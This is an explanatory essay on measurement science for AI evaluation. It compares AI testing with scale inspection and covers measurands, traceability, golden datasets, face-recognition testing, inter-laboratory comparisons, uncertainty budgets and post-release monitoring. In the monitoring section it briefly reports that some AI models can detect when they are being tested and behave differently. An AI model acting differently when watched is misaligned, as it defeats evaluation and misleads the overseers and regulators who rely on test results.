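Metrologists first specify exactly what quantity they intend to measure, which they call the measurand. For a scale weighing apples, the measurand is the apples' mass. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that AI evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid.

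"Accuracy on tax questions" is too vague to be a measurand. The tax office could instead specify the share of all letters about personal income tax received in 2026 that the model answers acceptably. It would also name the model version, fix the prompt, and count a reply as acceptable if two advisers would accept it under a published marking guide. If another office changes the prompt or the marking guide, it measures a different quantity, so the two results may differ even if neither office made a mistake.

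Units are harder to transfer to AI. In *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology* (2024), Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at LNE, the French metrology institute, examined each principle of metrology for the directors of national metrology institutes. Delaborde concluded that AI has commonly accepted metrics but no "units of measurement". A kilogram is the same mass whether it is of apples or cheese, but scores of 86% on a tax test and a law test don't represent equal amounts of a common quantity.

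A measurement can be useful even if it has no unit, as some physical measurements show. To find the Rockwell hardness of steel, for example, a machine presses a hard tip into the metal with a fixed force and converts the depth of the dent into a number. The procedure defines the quantity, and laboratories get matching results by following it and checking their machines on reference blocks of known hardness. A benchmark could work in the same way, with the important difference that a developer can prepare a model for a published benchmark by training on it.

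The idea of a maximum permissible error changes more when applied to AI. On a scale, the limit applies to every weighing, so a customer who buys 1 kg of apples should never lose more than 5 g. A melanoma detector's accuracy is an average over many patients, so it doesn't limit the error for any one of them. A detector with 90% sensitivity would meet the FDA's minimum and still miss one melanoma in ten.

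### Traceability and reference data

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to an accepted reference, with a known uncertainty at every step. This approach can be applied to AI when the output is a physical quantity. Delaborde's June 2025 talk, *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, describes Qumphy, a European project in which AI models estimate blood pressure from an optical sensor's pulse signal. Researchers can compare these estimates with readings from a calibrated blood-pressure monitor, in the same unit.

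For most AI systems, the chain ends in human judgment. The correct answer for a picture of a mole comes from a biopsy, but a pathologist has to interpret the tissue, and pathologists sometimes disagree. For a tax letter, the chain runs from the answer key to an adviser, then to the law and the courts. A tester can still estimate the uncertainty at each step, for instance by asking two advisers to answer the same 100 letters independently. For "reasoning", nobody has agreed on where the chain should end.

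Reference data could serve the same purpose as the inspector's test weights. The word "benchmark" originally meant something similar, a physical mark that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights, as Eriksson and colleagues note. Germany's metrology institute, PTB, has built a platform for testing medical AI. PTB first tried it on public heart scans that medical experts had assessed, according to Photonics BW, a German photonics network. The next planned step was a "golden dataset", the data equivalent of a reference object with known properties. The platform extends PTB's existing service of evaluating analysis software for industry, such as programs that calculate the dimensions of machine parts.

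A golden dataset needs more upkeep than a set of weights. It has to represent the right patients and scanners, and the experts' labels have to be good. PTB researchers reviewed the literature on such questions in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024). The institute also has to keep the data secret, which is unnecessary with weights because an honest scale-maker gains nothing from knowing that the inspector will use a 1 kg weight.

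Vinnova's *Metrologically based methods and tools* describes a Swedish project that plans to make measurements of AI performance traceable using item response theory, an exam theory that estimates ability and question difficulty together. The theory can link two tests that share some questions, so that a score on one predicts a score on the other. But the zero point of its ability scale is a convention, and the link holds only if the shared questions' difficulty relative to the other questions is the same for every model. The link would fail for a model that had memorised the shared questions. The project's first task is to review existing methods, so it has yet to show that such a scale would remain stable.

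### Fingerprints and faces

Biometric testing is the best working example of metrology for AI. NIST's draft paper *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) traces the agency's AI evaluations to the late 1960s, when it began testing fingerprint identification systems. NIST has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of AI systems, including many for face recognition.

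A typical face-recognition system calculates how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false match treats two people as one, which might let a stranger through a passport gate, and a false non-match rejects the right person. The rate of each error is a well-defined measurand once the tester has fixed the threshold and the type of photograph.

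The reference values are also unusually good, because the tester knows from records who is in each photograph and no expert has to judge whether two faces look alike. Photographs of 10,000 different people provide almost 50 million pairs to compare (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). If a system wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, the test will contain about 500 false matches, enough for a fairly precise estimate. Each photograph appears in 9,999 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the tester has to allow for this when calculating the margin of error.

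Engineers have replaced the methods inside face recognition systems, but the task of judging whether two pictures show the same person has stayed the same. NIST can therefore compare new systems with old ones on hidden data. It has also measured how error rates differ between demographic groups.

Even here, the results apply only to photographs like those used in the test. A system that works well on passport pictures may do much worse on blurred images from a shop's ceiling camera. The buyer needs to know which conditions the results cover, just as a shopkeeper needs to know the temperatures at which a scale is accurate.

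### When two laboratories disagree

Metrology institutes regularly send the same object to several laboratories and compare the results. A common measure of agreement is the normalised error:

normalised error = (result A − result B) ÷ √(U_A² + U_B²)

Here *U* is the margin of error that each laboratory reports, at about 95% coverage. A value above 1 or below −1 suggests that at least one laboratory has overlooked or underestimated a source of error. If laboratory A measures a model's accuracy as 86% ± 4 points and laboratory B measures it as 78% ± 5 points, the normalised error is 8 ÷ 6.4, or 1.25.

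If both laboratories used the same questions, the disagreement is more serious. Luck in the choice of questions affected both results equally, so it cannot explain the gap. The laboratories should therefore leave it out of *U*. If their remaining margins are 2.5 and 3 points, the normalised error rises to about 2. They could then swap prompts, settings and graders one at a time until they found the cause.

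National AI institutes have begun such comparisons. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes one that used the open model Llama-3.1 405B to explore differences in method, not to produce new findings about the model. France's LNE also took part in a study of how evaluations of language models differ across ten languages, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. The network's July 2026 agreement on common practices should make later comparisons easier.

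An open model is in one respect a better test object than a metal weight, because every laboratory can have an exact copy that doesn't wear out. But the laboratories also have to run it with the same numerical precision and software. A commercial model on the developer's servers is less suitable, because the developer may change it between two laboratories' tests. Laboratories also can't repeat a test if they don't have access to its dataset. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking (AISI summarises the argument).

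### Who tests the testers?

The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets competence requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, and its current version dates from 2017, according to Contrôles Essais Mesures. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has qualified staff, suitable equipment and validated methods, and then accredits it for particular tests, so accreditation for measuring the strength of steel does not cover measuring the accuracy of chatbots.

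The standard's general requirements could apply to AI testing with little change. An AI laboratory can keep records, validate its graders and estimate uncertainty. The difficulty lies in the methods it is supposed to follow. Delaborde told the institutes' directors that reference values and methods for assessing conformity were missing. An auditor can confirm that a laboratory followed its own procedure for testing recruitment software, but the accreditation will be worth little if the procedure is poor.

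LNE, a national metrology institute, has built facilities to test AI on stored data, in simulation, on physical machines, and in a mixture of simulation and physical testing. A simulation can repeat a robot's encounter with a pedestrian thousands of times with small variations, while a physical test gives more realistic results in fewer situations. Delaborde asked how anyone could calibrate a simulated test bench. One way would be to run the same 50 encounters in simulation and in physical tests, and check whether the robot fails in the same ones.

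The institute is also developing evaluation tools for the authorities that will enforce EU product rules, in a project financed by the European Commission. LNE's group had 39 accreditations in 2025, but the AI pages of its activity report mention none for AI tests. Demand has also been slow. Vie publique's *Inspection du LNE* (2024), an official audit, found that LNE's AI research was active but that commercial returns were taking time to appear. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules has probably made testing less urgent for manufacturers.

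### Adding up the uncertainty

An uncertainty budget lists every known source of error in a measurement, estimates the size of each and combines them. Metrologists follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of about 200 questions. The figures in this budget are invented:

| Source of uncertainty | How the tester could estimate it | Size (points) | Size squared |
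|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Variation between questions | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| Prompt format | Scores under several equally reasonable prompts | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Repeated runs | Scores on the same questions and prompt | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Answer key | Expert review of a random sample of answers | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the four sources are independent, their squares add up:

combined uncertainty = √(7.84 + 2.25 + 1.00 + 1.00) = √12.09 = about 3.5 points

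Doubling this gives a margin of about 7 points, so the result is 80% ± 7, with roughly 95% coverage. A leaderboard that allowed only for the choice of questions would show ± 5.6.

The uncertainty budget also shows where to spend money. Eliminating the three smaller sources would lower the combined uncertainty only from 3.5 to 2.8 points. Using four times as many questions would halve the largest source and lower the total to about 2.5 points.

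The simple standard error from a single run already includes the model's inconsistency, so a separate line for repeated runs would count it twice. The first line must therefore cover only the differences between questions, which NIST's mixed model can separate from inconsistency. The tester should correct the score for errors that always push it in one direction. If the review shows that a faulty answer key lowers the score by 2 points, the tester should add 2 points and list only the uncertainty in that correction.

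LNE concentrates on two sources of uncertainty, the data and repeatability, according to the Académie des technologies (2024). Much of the work at metrology institutes, however, concerns the uncertainty of a single output from an AI system. Knowing that a blood-pressure estimate of 130 could be off by 10 can help a doctor with that patient, but an employer choosing between two products needs to know the uncertainty of their overall accuracy.

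European metrologists wanted to extend the GUM to AI. *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from EURAMET, the association of Europe's metrology institutes, invited proposals for a project of up to three years, with at least three case studies and expected EU funding of about €2.1 million. EURAMET wrote that a lack of generally accepted metrics was holding up standards for AI testing. Its *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation* marks the topic "Not Funded". Nine of the 18 topics in the group were funded, including work on optical clocks and the redefinition of the second, so the decision does not mean that EURAMET thought the topic unimportant. But Article 15(2) names metrology authorities as partners, and this would have been an obvious project for them.

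No budget can include an error that the tester has not thought of or cannot estimate. If the model memorised some of the questions, its true accuracy may be well below 73%, the bottom of the range. The budget also leaves out the difference between test questions and real cases, unless the tester has measured it.

The most serious error that an uncertainty estimate omits is choosing the wrong quantity to measure. A scale can weigh a melon to the nearest 5 g without helping a shopper who wants a ripe one. The American insurers' algorithm for selecting patients had the same fault, and reducing the uncertainty in its cost predictions would not have fixed it. A narrower margin might even have made the error harder to notice, because it would have looked reassuring.

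### Checking the system after release

Inspectors recheck scales because readings drift as the scales wear. An AI system's accuracy can change for more reasons. The mix of letters at the tax office may shift, or parliament may change the law. The developer may also update the model, which is more like replacing the scale overnight than like gradual wear.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from NIST's AI centre, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a shortage of trusted methods and standards at almost every step of monitoring. They asked how to set a baseline, how far performance may fall before someone has to act, and how to keep up with suppliers' frequent releases. The report collects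 experts' opinions, so it is a good guide to what they find difficult but cannot show how often deployed systems deteriorate.

The lack of correct answers to check against is probably the hardest problem. An inspector can test a scale with a weight of known mass, but nobody knows the right reply to a new tax letter until an adviser has worked it out. Rao and colleagues cite research that found such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. User feedback is a poor substitute. Workshop participants expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys.

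The tax office could combine two checks. After every model update, it could rerun 200 old letters whose correct answers it knows. This would cost little and show whether the new version had become worse at familiar work, but it could not detect a change in the letters people send. An adviser would have to mark a random sample of new replies each month to detect that.

A small sample gives only a rough warning that accuracy has fallen. Suppose the model's accuracy was 86% at release, and an adviser marks 50 replies a month. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the office might investigate whenever 38 or fewer replies are correct. It would get a false alarm about once in 25 months. But if accuracy fell by 10 points, to 76%, the office would still miss the drop in nearly half of the months. It could mark more replies each month, or combine several months' results, though combining them would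 delay the warning.

The office can also monitor the letters themselves. A program could detect that the share of letters about rental income had doubled, even without having the correct replies. This would be a good reason to mark an extra sample, but it would not prove that accuracy had fallen.

Checks on real work also help with a problem that does not arise with scales. Rao and colleagues note that some AI models can detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently. The drawback is privacy, since the letters contain personal details and an outside monitor may have no right to read them.

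The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. This resembles the later checks on scales, but the provider largely monitors itself, and the Act does not specify how much accuracy a system may lose. The scale directive, by contrast, sets the permissible error in use at twice the limit for a new scale. A provider could set a similar rule for itself. For example, the maker of a melanoma detector might declare 90% sensitivity at release and promise to investigate if sensitivity falls below 85% in a sample of a stated size.

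When NIST released the report, it listed how often to check among the unanswered questions (NIST (2026)). A fixed interval suits gradual wear, but for AI it would make more sense to add a check whenever the model, the law or the mix of cases changes.

### Can these tools work for general AI?

Many metrologists think their methods will carry over to AI if they adapt them. Zeuner and Couvreur, in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, argue that AI applications used in metrology should be verified before use and at regular intervals afterwards. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) describe how NPL researchers have made uncertainty central to their work on trustworthy AI. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), better metrology would also reduce the need for large safety margins. A regulator that knows a dangerous capability only to within 20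 points has to intervene much earlier than one that knows it to within 5.

Sceptics object that a general ability has no unit or reference standard. In a 2021 draft, NIST doubted that anyone could develop one meaningful metric or method for all of AI, because the applications, settings and relevant properties vary too much. It added that it could not cover every application separately, even with great effort. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect observables. A tester can read a model's electricity use from a meter, but has to infer its reasoning ability from its answers.

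Physical metrology never had a single measure for everything, so NIST's point is compatible with a metrology of AI. The OIML Bulletin (2024) lists separate European directives from the 1970s and 1980s for mercury thermometers, taximeters, electricity meters, tyre-pressure gauges and many other instruments. Legislators did not try to define accuracy for measuring instruments in general. Regulators could likewise write one set of rules for melanoma detectors and another for recruitment software.

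More fundamentally, AI systems often behave less smoothly than scales. A scale's sensor responds gradually to the load, so an inspector who finds the scale accurate at 1, 2 and 5 kg can safely assume that it is accurate at 3 kg, and a few tests can cover its whole range. A language model may answer two versions of a question correctly and fail a third that looks almost the same, so a tester needs a large random sample and learns only an average. If the model accepts any request in any language, nobody can list the full range of cases to sample from.

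The other common objection is that AI changes too quickly for standards to keep up. One source in the NIST monitoring report warns that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. This is a strong argument against putting a fixed set of questions into a standard, since models may soon solve or memorise them, but a weaker one against rules for measurement. The scale directive limits error without prescribing a particular sensor, so manufacturers can change the technology without waiting for a new law. A rule that every accuracy figure needs a defined measurand and an uncertainty budget could last as long as those limits.

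### Narrow tasks first

The comparison with a scale works best for tasks that have clear reference values and change slowly:

| Task | Where the reference value comes from | What could make an old result invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate blood pressure from a pulse signal | A calibrated instrument | A new sensor or different patients |
| Decide whether two photographs show the same person | Identity records | A different type of camera or picture |
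| Detect melanoma | Biopsies and pathologists' judgment | New cameras or a different mix of patients |
| Answer letters about income tax | Tax advisers' judgment | A change in the law, the letters or the model |
| Reason in general | No agreed source | Almost any new model or definition |

For the first two tasks, a metrology institute could provide a service close to the one it provides for scales, with reference data, comparisons between laboratories and a stated uncertainty. Melanoma detection needs more expert judgment but has a clear medical outcome. The European Commission would probably achieve more by funding reference data for a few such products than by looking for a general measure of AI accuracy.

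The accuracy of a general-purpose model can still be measured on a narrow task. A tax office, for example, can publish how often one version of a model, with one prompt, answers a defined set of letters correctly. If it also publishes an uncertainty budget, another office can repeat the test and compare the results. But the result applies only to that combination of model, prompt and letters, so the office must measure again when it changes the prompt or the developer replaces the model.
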